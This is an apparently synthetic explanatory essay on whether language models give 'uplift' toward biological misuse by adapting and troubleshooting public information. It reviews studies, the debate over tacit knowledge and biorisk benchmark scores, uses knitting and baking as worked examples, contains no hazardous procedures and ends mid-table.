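# How language models fit published technical information to a particular situation, and what this adds to the risk of misuse

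## What is meant by AI "uplift" when the facts are already public?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Since 2023, researchers, governments and the companies that build them have argued about whether the models make it easier to misuse technical knowledge, for instance to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Biology has had most of the attention, partly because a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it.

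The dispute is over uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test their models for uplift, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 overview of the dispute.

Sceptics argue that a chatbot adds little when it repeats technical information, because journals, textbooks and websites already carry much of what an attacker might want to know. In *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) argued in July that reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models for now. When militants reportedly took a chatbot's advice about motorcycles, Pearl remarked that a reputable book on riding would probably have helped them too. AI companies use the same defence when journalists show them alarming conversations. A Google spokesperson told The New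 York Times that one set of chats had presented publicly available information, and OpenAI's spokesperson said much the same about a suspect in India who had consulted ChatGPT, according to *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, 2026), a reprint of the Times's April report. A company can consistently say this and still test for uplift, because one transcript may add nothing even if the model could help someone a good deal over several weeks.

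The reply is that a book is the same for every reader, and someone who has different equipment or whose first attempt failed cannot ask it questions.

### Uplift needs a baseline

How much a model adds depends on what the person would have used instead. Researchers call this the baseline, meaning the tools the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains this choice by noting that the internet is the alternative people can most easily reach.

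An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Suppose 100 people who have never knitted try to make a sweater that fits. Fifty of them have the internet, and 20 succeed. The other 50 have the internet and a language model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. If the researchers had instead compared the model's users with people who had no help, of whom 2 in 50 succeed, the uplift would have looked like 56 points, though 36 of those could have come from the internet alone.

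Uplift compares how a person does with the tool to how the same person would do without it. This can't be measured directly, because nobody can attempt an unfamiliar task for the first time twice. Researchers instead run a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a group with the tool or a group without it. If the groups are large enough, talent and prior knowledge are spread roughly evenly between them, so the difference in their results estimates the tool's effect.

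Most of the argument concerns novices, people with little or no training in the field, but each study has its own definition of the term. An MIT exercise in 2023 left out anyone with graduate training in the sciences. Anthropic's researchers worry about people with "basic STEM backgrounds", meaning some grounding in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. An engineer who has never studied biology could count as a novice in one study and not in another.

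### Four kinds of help

A model might find facts, combine facts from several places, fit them to one person's situation, or help when an attempt goes wrong. The facts being public matters much more for some of these kinds of help than for others, and the sweater example shows why.

Finding means locating a pattern, which a search engine does well. Combining takes more work because the facts the knitter needs are in different places. The number of stitches is in the pattern, the yarn's thickness is on its label, and the fact that this fibre stretches in the wash is on a third page.

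The next step is adaptation, which means changing a general procedure to suit particular materials, equipment, skills and limits. Suppose the pattern asks for 110 stitches, at 22 stitches to every 10 centimetres, to make a front panel 50 centimetres wide. A knitter with thicker yarn gets only 18 stitches to 10 centimetres, so following the pattern exactly would produce a panel 61 centimetres wide. This knitter needs 90 stitches. That number isn't in the pattern, although every fact needed to calculate it is either public or can be measured from the knitter's own work.

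Troubleshooting means finding out why an attempt failed and what to change. The sweater may still come out too wide. The knitter may have measured a test square before washing it, or may knit more loosely over a long evening than over a small square. Knitting books cover both causes, but the knitter still has to work out which one spoiled this sweater.

A knitting pattern is static information, meaning facts fixed in a document that is the same for every reader and can't be questioned about a particular case. The contrast with a model is easy to exaggerate, because a careful author can answer some questions in advance. Good patterns print numbers for several sizes, and good manuals have a chapter on common mistakes. Readers can also ask strangers on internet forums. But an author can only cover the cases they thought of, readers have to recognise which case applies, and strangers may take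 days to reply or never do so.

Sceptics therefore have their strongest case on finding information, but even there they usually concede that it takes some skill. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists held that much, if not all, of the relevant information is open to anyone who searches the internet with above-average skill, a description that excludes half the population. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that there is "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a fully assembled answer and hunting for the pieces, probably without success.

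The discussion below focuses on combining, fitting and troubleshooting, because a person could have every relevant document and still need help with these. Few studies distinguish between the kinds of help. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, ask future researchers to measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. They also warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratory work.

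### From a classroom exercise to the tech-support comparison

The public debate goes back to a one-hour exercise in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four non-scientists questioned chatbots about how somebody might cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots and could ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at most 25 questions. The data were the groups' reports to the class at the end on what they had learned. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified agents that could cause a pandemic, language models would make them widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

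An hour's class is weak support for such a large conclusion. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how far the same students would have got with an hour of ordinary searching. They could also use search engines on their own devices during the exercise, and they had already heard experts lecture on deliberate pandemics. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of this, describing the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records. They also said that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process.

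The exercise also did not cover the kinds of help that matter most now. The students found facts and combined them into the outline of a plan, but they had no time to have a chatbot take them through a procedure. Soice and colleagues did not think this mattered much, because the published instructions were already so detailed. People who worry about uplift today tend to argue nearly the opposite, that a novice's difficulties begin when they try to follow published instructions.

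*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) set out that other view in the same month. Sandbrink noted that the MIT exercise had no control group and left open whether the models of the day taught better than a search engine. But models, unlike search engines, can draw many sources together, pitch the result to a non-expert, and raise variables that the user did not know to ask about. A beginning knitter who has never heard that yarn thickness changes the stitch count, for example, will not search for it. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot, later told The New York Times that the chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask.

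In Sandbrink's historical example, a scientist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had access to relevant written procedures, but these were not enough to prevent failure at a laboratory step. Sandbrink suggested that tailored instructions and help with troubleshooting might have changed that. Nobody can know whether they would have, and the cult's biological programme also failed for other reasons.

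### The sceptics' case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made a careful early case for the sceptical position. They argued that the key question is marginal risk, meaning how much danger a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as the internet, already allow. They criticised the MIT exercise for omitting that comparison. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, and at OpenAI did include it, and neither team found a statistically significant gain from using a model. Peppin and colleagues also quoted the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which judged in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they offered nothing new "beyond what is already available on the internet".

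The Commission's inference assumes that new information is the only thing a model could contribute. Peppin and colleagues make a better argument that does not depend on this assumption. Access to information is only an early stage. A person must also get materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work, test the result and release it, and a better explanation may not make any of that easier. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They knew of no empirical study that had measured how help with information affects the later stages, and they did not rule out that more capable models would do more.

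As of late 2024, sceptics had evidence that models added little to information and planning, but almost nobody had evidence on whether models helped people fit published information to their particular situation or troubleshoot during the work. It was reasonable then to say that popular fears went beyond the data, though the data did not show that interactive help was worthless.

### The assistant and the website

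In a September 2025 post, Anthropic's researchers focused on a model's ability to interact with the user. They wrote that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help in real time when somebody has trouble with a complex and unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model might act as "a true assistant" by steering the user to reliable sources, supplying practical know-how that is hard to find in writing, and interpreting the user's own data on the spot. They acknowledged that trials in which people only write plans leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

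In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "my concern is not merely fixed or static knowledge". He feared that a model could guide someone of average ability through a long process that might otherwise go wrong, helping to fix problems as they came up, much as tech support helps a customer who does not understand computers. He expected this to take weeks or months.

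The comparison with technical support is a good one. A support technician often works from manuals the customer could download, and is paid to ask what is on the screen and rule out causes. But this only works if the customer can see and describe what is happening, which is easier with an error message than with an experiment.

According to Amodei, sceptics argued in 2023 that all the relevant information was already available on Google. Amodei replied that this was never true, because some key steps and much practical know-how could not be found there, and that by the end of that year models were supplying information that Google could not. Sceptics then argued that models could not help with the whole process. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

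This combines two separate claims. One is that some of the facts were never really public, which would mean the sceptics are wrong about what is on the internet. The other is that a model helps by debugging, which could be true even if the sceptics are entirely right about the internet. The historical account is also a little unfair to the sceptics. Peppin and colleagues were still making the internet argument at the end of 2024, citing two controlled comparisons. Those comparisons fit poorly with Amodei's claim about 2023, although small studies can easily miss a modest effect.

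The objection Amodei takes most seriously is about patience rather than information. Following months of help takes months of patience, which most of the disturbed people who might want to kill at random may not have. Amodei thinks this is weak protection, because ideologically driven groups do plan for a long time.

### Is a tailored answer still only a document?

The sceptics' argument has also changed. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley insists that written procedures are not universal. Equipment, supplies, water and local expertise differ between sites, so a procedure that worked in one laboratory needs changing for the next. Amodei would presumably agree with this. But Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a model's answer is just more text, which does not give a novice the skill to carry out the work or adjust it to local conditions.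 On this view, a novice also cannot tell when the advice is wrong, and experts, who can judge it better, still have to check it in the laboratory.

This objection is much stronger than "it is all on Google", and it changes what the two camps disagree about. Both now accept that documents alone are not enough. They differ over how much of the missing part a model can put into words, and how often a beginner can act on those words correctly. This unwritten part is called tacit knowledge, and several researchers think that sceptics rely on it too heavily. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments based on it may create a false sense of security. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a similar complaint from the standpoint of people who have spent years in laboratories.

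Later evidence gives some support to Ouagrham-Gormley's worry about bad advice. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) reviewed novices' conversations with models during a laboratory trial the year before, and found that the models had often been wrong. A novice who follows wrong advice fails even with good manual skills. But better models give wrong advice less often, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026.

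## What do published procedures leave out?

Trained scientists often fail to make a published method work, even when the method is sound and they have the right equipment. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible research just not reproducible* (2017) objected to treating results as suspect unless others can repeat them, because much accurate research is hard to repeat. Inexperience therefore can't be the only reason people fail with correct instructions. Studies of harmless research in physics and biology show what else was missing.

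### Copying a laser

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing British physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

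Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed, and the physicists had to call or go back.

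Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have done the work but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask missed the important details.

In other cases the experts themselves did not know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to machine them that precisely could not make them, and Collins estimated that this lost it perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

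Collins twice heard of people who had tried to learn to build the laser from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. Every laboratory that taught another successfully had a working laser of its own. A language model is in much the same position as the go-between, because it has learned from a great deal of writing about laboratory work but has never done any, so it may not be able to stand in for an expert. However, two anecdotes are weak evidence, and a go-between in 1971 had far less to draw on than a model has now.

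Collins admitted that a new field suited his argument unusually well, because the physicists could not have learned its unwritten skills as students. He also noted that some of the writing had improved. One later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Even with this detail, when an American laboratory decided to follow the article, its staff first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct. The call answered their question, and afterward they decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

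### Repeating cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, reported that they could not design a complete protocol for any of these experiments from the paper alone. They needed a few clarifications for 17 experiments and some for another 77. For the other 99, just over half, they rated the clarifications as moderate, strong or extreme.

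The missing details were mostly mundane, such as a catalogue number, the density of the cells, or the exact days of a measurement. The original authors could often supply them. Errington and colleagues rated the authors as very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% the authors were no help at all or never replied. One group answered a request for details by writing that "a standard procedure was used". Another shared a useful extra test it had left out of its paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

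More problems appeared once the laboratory work began, even though other experts had by then reviewed the protocols and the teams often had the original materials. The teams started 76 experiments, and 51 of these (67%) needed changes to the protocol. They could make the changes in full for 21 of the 51 (41%). The size of a change had almost no correlation (0.01) with how fully the team could make it.

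In one of these experiments, the team did not see a signal they needed before they could continue. They selected cells that gave a stronger signal, ran a pilot study to find a better timetable, and got the experiment to work. In another, they obtained fresh materials and tried changes that the original authors had suggested, but still had to give up.

The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments, but that fraction is a poor measure of missing know-how. Costs rose, some authors would not share materials, and the paperwork for one material took more than a year. Some of the original findings may also have been wrong, in which case better instructions would not have helped. The count of zero out of 193 is stronger evidence because it concerns only what the papers described.

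These figures are also hard to apply to other people who follow written procedures. The replicators had professional laboratories and expert reviewers, which a novice lacks. But they also had to stay close enough to the original method for the test to be fair, while someone who only wants the end product can change whatever isn't working.

### Stirring or rocking

The missing detail can be very small. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reproducible research* (2014) describes two breast cancer laboratories, one in Berkeley and one in Boston, that were collaborating on a procedure to break down breast tissue and sort the cells by type. They could not reproduce each other's results. Hines and colleagues published the story in *Cell Reports* in 2014. According to PBS's *Why Should Scientific Results Be Reproducible?*, the two groups found the cause by doing the experiment side by side. One was stirring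 its samples vigorously, while the other was rocking them fairly gently. When both handled the samples the same way, their results agreed.

Anyone can write "rock gently" once they know it matters. Neither laboratory was hiding this detail, but neither could have given it when asked generally for the method, because nobody had realised it made a difference.

In *The risk of the replication drive*, Mina Bissell, who led the Berkeley laboratory, warns that the slightest shift in the surroundings of sensitive cells can alter the results, "something a newcomer might not spot". A scientist whose field is under suspicion has an obvious reason to blame the people who try to repeat its work, but independent evidence supports her general point. The 2026 review *Application of human induced pluripotent stem cells for tissue modeling and therapy* describes a comparison of nerve cells that different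 teams had grown from the same stem cells with the same protocols. Differences between the teams accounted for up to 60% of the variation in the results. The causes included habits that publications often don't disclose, such as whether anyone fed the cells at weekends.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge may be unwritten because it is hard to put into words, or only because nobody has written it down. Collins (2001) credited the chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. Collins's 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided it into three kinds according to what keeps it from being explicit.

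Relational tacit knowledge is know-how that people could put into words but haven't, because of how they deal with one another. They may want to keep it secret, think it too obvious to mention, misjudge what the other person needs, or not realise that they know it. A designer who always knits with wooden needles, which grip the yarn, may never think to mention them in a pattern. Most of the gaps that investigators identified in the laser and cancer studies were of this kind. Text can supply this knowledge if somebody has noticed it.

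Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people learn through practice. A physicist can write down how a cyclist keeps a bicycle upright, but a beginner who reads the explanation will still fall off. Knitters also need practice to keep an even tension on the yarn. Written instructions can describe a good result or explain which bad habit causes which fault, and this may shorten the practice learners need, but it can't replace it.

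People disagree about how much bodily skill laboratory work requires. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biology is closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences, because people learn it by watching someone and then failing repeatedly under supervision. An instruction to handle a liquid gently doesn't specify how gently, and experienced workers judge this by feel. A reader with experience of such work commented under the essay that this was exaggerated, and that basic hand-eye coordination is enough for the vast majority of the liquids involved. Neither offers measurements, and both could be right about different procedures.

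Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society. Taber (2013), in a review of the book, reports that Collins thinks of individuals as parasites on the knowledge that society holds. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes a sense of what local drivers expect, which differs from city to city. In a laboratory, the equivalent might be knowing what colleagues mean by "a standard procedure", or when a result is clean enough to trust.

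Collins argued in 2010 that machines lack this kind of knowledge. That claim is harder to defend now, because language models learn from an enormous amount of a society's writing and usually interpret ordinary requests correctly. A model could probably make a good guess at what "a standard procedure" means in a given field, but it is much less likely to be right about practices that one particular laboratory has never written down.

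The three kinds are hard to separate in practice. According to Taber, the craft knowledge that scientists sometimes can't pass on without exchanging staff counts as collective. But the difference between stirring and rocking took only a few words to explain once the two laboratories had found it.

### The sceptic's dilemma

Sceptics of uplift can argue that a model adds nothing, whether or not written facts are enough to carry out a dangerous procedure. If they are enough, the internet already provides them. If they aren't, writing can't convey the missing part, so a machine that produces writing can't convey it either.

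Olvera's essay comes close to the second half of this argument. Olvera writes that AI can contribute less, at least for now, if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice. But Olvera does not accept the first half, and thinks AI would make a large difference if finding information were the hard part.

The dilemma is weak because know-how missing from existing documents can still be put into words. The American laser builders had an unusually detailed article and still learned something useful from a telephone call. Many of the original cancer researchers filled in missing details when the replicators asked.

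Other know-how is already in writing but scattered. A detail that a paper leaves out may be in an equipment manual, a student's thesis or an old forum answer. Films of experiments also show movements that are difficult to describe. All of this can fairly be counted as part of the internet baseline, since a patient person could find it, but that person would still have to know that something is missing and what to search for. For example, the laser builders who struggled to machine their electrodes had no reason to search for banister rail.

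The first half of the dilemma is weak for new research, where the cancer project could not work from the papers alone. It is much stronger for old and routine techniques, which have textbooks, training videos and ready-made kits.

This reply shows that a model could help, but not that it will. Know-how that nobody has written down is also missing from a model's training text, so the model can help only by inferring the detail from similar cases or by asking the user about it. Before the two breast cancer laboratories worked side by side, a model could not have told them that stirring was the cause. It might have listed the way they agitated the samples among many other differences to check, which would have helped, but a bad list could have wasted months of their time.

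The dilemma therefore does not prove that models add nothing. How much they add depends on how much of the missing know-how is relational and how much of that is in the text they learn from.

### How high is the barrier?

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) makes the fullest historical case that the barrier is high. It argues that developing biological weapons is difficult, slow and expensive, and rarely achieves the expected results however much a government or group invests. It draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

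In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley returns to a Soviet case in which an institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent extensive instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, the plant needed three additional years of experiments to adapt the procedure to its equipment, its staff's knowledge and local conditions, and the resulting product differed from the original.

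Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work together, but objects to analysts who treat that part as the whole. Some skills are so unconscious that neither teacher nor learner notices when they are passed on. Teams also have collective knowledge that no single member holds, and they tend to lose it when they break up. The way an organisation divides its work can help or hinder learning, and secret programmes usually choose arrangements that hinder it because they are trying to avoid detection.

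The Soviet case is good evidence that documents, samples and trained staff may not be enough, but its implications for language models are less clear. The visiting scientists both explained and demonstrated, and the account does not separate what they said from what they showed. Much of the delay also came from fitting a general procedure to a particular site, and people worried about uplift expect models to help with that. Ouagrham-Gormley is probably right that experts would still have to test a model's advice in the laboratory, but a model that suggested better things to test could save them time.

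Brent and McKelvey, writing for RAND, think the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated. As the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains, they use a narrower definition, under which knowledge stops being tacit once somebody can put it into words. They break the supposed barrier into separate abilities and argue that each can be put into words, possibly by a model.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training who built a bomb after teaching himself largely from online sources. He had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and deal repeatedly with unexpected problems. They argue that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations that worry biosecurity specialists.

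The example shows that a determined person can sometimes do without a teacher. But he did it before today's language models existed, so it also supports the first half of the sceptic's dilemma, that the internet was already enough. A model might have saved him time or mistakes, but one case can't show how much. It also can't show how many people tried something similar and failed, since most failures would never have become public. And his work was in chemistry, a skill that may not carry over to working with living material.

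Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a hazardous biological procedure and concluded that the models gave accurate guidance. This is evidence that much of the know-how can be put into words, but it doesn't show that a novice could act on the guidance.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ouagrham-Gormley counts the skills of teams and organisations as tacit knowledge, while Brent and McKelvey focus on what a motivated person needs to be told. Both could be right if some steps need only an explanation and others need practice or a team. They would still disagree about whether a small group could get through every step.

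The failure of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult in Sandbrink's example, does not settle this either, because the little that outsiders know about it fits two explanations. Olvera points out that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and trained specialists, and blames its failure on a lack of experience with the particular steps involved. The reader who disputed Olvera's account of laboratory skill attributes it to "freakish incompetence" that other groups might not repeat.

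Secret programmes and lone offenders leave few records, and none of these cases allows a comparison between people who had a model and similar people who did not. Olvera complains that most tests of AI models in biology have focused on textbook knowledge. Few were designed to measure whether access to a model changes the results of real tasks.

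## How does a language model fit general information to one situation?

Suppose a recipe for a white loaf calls for 500 g of strong bread flour and 350 g of water, in a tin measuring 23 by 13 by 7 cm. A baker has a smaller tin, 20 by 10 by 7 cm, a weaker flour with less protein, and an oven that doesn't quite reach the recipe's temperature. Baking websites cover tin sizes, weak flour and cool ovens on separate pages, so every fact the baker needs is public, but none of those pages gives a recipe for this loaf.

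A language model can write text fitted to one situation, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of pages for the reader to open. This section describes the steps separately, although a model may do several of them in a single reply.

### From a description to an answer

The baker first describes the situation by typing the measurements or photographing the tin and the flour, since many current models accept pictures. Pictures help most when someone can see something but can't name it. In its 2025 post, Anthropic cited the subtle visual cues that mark the timing of a reaction as an example of laboratory skill that is hard to put into words. Similarly, a beginner can photograph a sticky dough without knowing that bakers call it slack. With a search engine, the baker would have to turn the situation into search terms, which requires already knowing what matters in it.

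The model then uses the description to shape its answer. It writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and calculates how likely each possible next token is given the conversation so far. Once the conversation includes the baker's measurements, "335 g of flour" becomes more likely than "500 g". The measurements change only the text the model is continuing, and what it learned in training stays the same. With a search engine, readers have to adapt the information to their situation themselves.

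### Joining facts from different places

The baker's answer depends on how the amount of dough scales with the size of the tin, how much water weak flour holds, and how a cool oven changes the baking time. A model may have learned these facts in training, or it may search the web and add the results to the conversation. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) classifies the first case as closed-book question answering, because the model answers without consulting any documents.

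*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that no single training document contained. The researchers were concerned that developers might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough hints for a model to rebuild it. Using harmless material, they gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, extra training on thousands of statements about the distance between a well-known city and a place identified only as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added random errors to the distances. When they then asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer that it was Paris, and could name the country and a typical food. It did this without the distances in its prompt and without writing out any reasoning.

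The models had this ability, but not reliably. In a task with 19 mathematical functions, the model failed to learn some of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared the two. GPT-3.5 did worse when they put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt instead of training it on them, though they did not let it reason in writing. The task with hidden cities also differs from the baker's problem, because it supplied 5,045 consistent statements about each of five cities, while the baker's problem needs a few facts that may each appear on a different page.

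Newer studies use "two-hop" questions, which need two facts in sequence and are closer to the baker's problem. For example, how much water the flour in the blue bag will take depends on which flour the bag holds and how much water that flour takes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research in which models failed such questions although they could state each fact separately. Sometimes the model's internal calculation produced the linking fact partway through, but the later stages often didn't use it.

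*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reported in November that this ability barely emerges even in models with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Every model could complete a simple sentence about a person's birth year at least 99% of the time. When the answer depended on an intermediate person the question didn't ask about, only the largest models of the standard design answered about half the questions correctly. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

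Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed models that combined two facts almost perfectly when the training rewarded only the final answer. When they trained such a model to predict every token, which is how ordinary language models learn, its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

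These results matter less because a model doesn't have to reach the baker's answer in a single step. It can write "the new tin holds 1,400 cubic centimetres" and then use that sentence in the next step. Both November studies deliberately tested whether models could combine facts without writing out the steps, and they used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They are good evidence that a model that knows two facts may not combine them, but weak evidence about an assistant that works through a problem in writing.

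Looking facts up also helps if the search finds the right ones. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a model on 19 questions, each needing two facts from a collection of 500 about medicines. The model got none right without the collection and 6 right with all 500 facts in the prompt. When a separate system fetched only the relevant facts, the model got 15 right. The test is tiny and the paper was promoting the fetching system, but the results suggest that finding the two relevant facts can be harder than combining them.

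A search engine leaves nearly all of this to the reader. It will find a page on weak flour and a page on tin sizes, but the reader has to notice that both affect the water, and decide which page to believe if they disagree. Models may have some advantage with conflicting sources, though not when the common view is wrong. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned more from sources that agreed with the rest of their training data than from sources that contradicted it.

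### Filling gaps and changing the numbers

A recipe might end with "shape, prove and bake", where "prove" means leave to rise. The author assumes that readers will grease the tin, cover the dough so that it doesn't dry out, and wait until it has nearly reached the rim. These steps are relational tacit knowledge, and a model can fill them in because other recipes in its training text spell them out. A reader could also find them with a search engine, but only after noticing that they were missing.

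The old tin holds 23 × 13 × 7 = 2,093 cubic centimetres and the new one 20 × 10 × 7 = 1,400, so the scale factor for the quantities is 1,400 ÷ 2,093, or about 0.67. That gives about 335 g of flour and 234 g of water. Weaker flour absorbs less water, so it makes sense to reduce the water again, perhaps from 70% of the flour's weight to 65%, which is about 218 g.

Baking time doesn't scale by the same factor. A smaller loaf bakes faster and a cooler oven bakes more slowly, and the baker hasn't given enough information to calculate the net effect exactly. A careful answer would give a rough number of minutes and a way to check that the loaf is done, such as a temperature of about 95°C in the middle.

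The order of the steps may change as well. If the recipe has the baker switch on the oven near the end of the rise, an oven that heats slowly may not be hot in time. Dough made with weak flour can collapse if it is left too long, so this baker should switch the oven on earlier.

Online calculators will convert one tin size to another, but the reader still has to decide which numbers to convert. A beginner who also multiplied the baking time by 0.67 would probably take a raw loaf out of the cool oven.

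### Asking for what is missing

The baker hasn't mentioned the temperature of the kitchen or the age of the yeast, but a model can respond with questions about them. The useful questions are those whose answers would change the advice. Dough may need twice as long to rise in a cold kitchen as in a warm one, so the temperature is worth asking about, while the colour of the mixing bowl is not. A search engine returns pages for whatever the baker typed, so the baker has to know to include the kitchen's temperature in the query.

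A model can also answer as if the baker's kitchen were typical, without getting the details first. That answer will look just as complete as one based on the actual kitchen, so the baker may never learn that it rests on an assumption.

### When the loaf comes out dense

Suppose the baker follows the adapted recipe and gets a dense loaf. Three causes are likely in this kitchen. The dough may have risen too little, because the room was cold or the yeast was old. It may have risen for longer than weak flour could support, and collapsed. Or it may have risen properly but not baked through in the cool oven. The baker can't try every remedy at once, because a longer rise would fix the first problem but make the second worse.

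Asking how high the dough was when it went into the oven can separate these causes. If it had barely risen, it needed more time or fresher yeast. If it stood well above the rim and wobbled, it had risen too long. If it was about level with the rim, the rise was probably fine and the oven is the most likely cause. If the three causes are equally likely and each remedy cures only its own cause, a baker who tries the remedies in turn will need two more loaves on average to get a good one. Answering the question first reduces that to one.

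A search for "dense bread" finds pages that list all three causes and a dozen others, each correct for some loaves. The reader has to work out which one applies. The model's question helps only if the true cause is among the candidates and the baker remembers what the dough looked like. In a laboratory, the equivalent observation may require an instrument, or training that a novice doesn't have.

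### What troubleshooting tests measure

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, to compare how well models troubleshoot. One of them, ProtocolQA, uses published laboratory protocols in which a step has been changed or removed. The model has to work out which step to correct, choosing from a list of answers, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a harder version with 108 of these questions. The model gets a description of what happened when somebody followed the faulty protocol and has to explain the fix in its own words. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer the questions for comparison.

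This resembles the dense loaf example, but Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that the correct protocol is public, so a real user could look it up. They also doubted that errors planted by a question writer resemble the ones people make.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a better guide to what a model adds to the information already on the internet. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, describes 322 questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, with a focus on troubleshooting. They cover methods that could have harmful uses, but exclude overtly hazardous material. Ho and Berg explain that the writers intended the questions to be ones that nobody could find online, and that many rely on tacit knowledge. Chan and colleagues report that in early 2025 the best model got 43.8% right, while virologists with internet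 access got 22.1% right on questions in their own specialities.

Strict marking helps explain why experts scored only 22%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that each question presents four to ten statements, and that an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get the whole question right only 26% of the time. At 91% per statement, the figure rises to 57%. A model can therefore score more than twice as high as the experts with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

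Scores have risen since early 2025. The ones below, all from 2026, come from SecureBio, Reflection AI, Anthropic and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

| Model | Tested by | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, before release | SecureBio | Full test, with images | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.2, the best of 13 freely downloadable models | Reflection AI | 107 text-only questions from a July 2026 revision | 56.4% |
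| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Updated version, with images | 58% |
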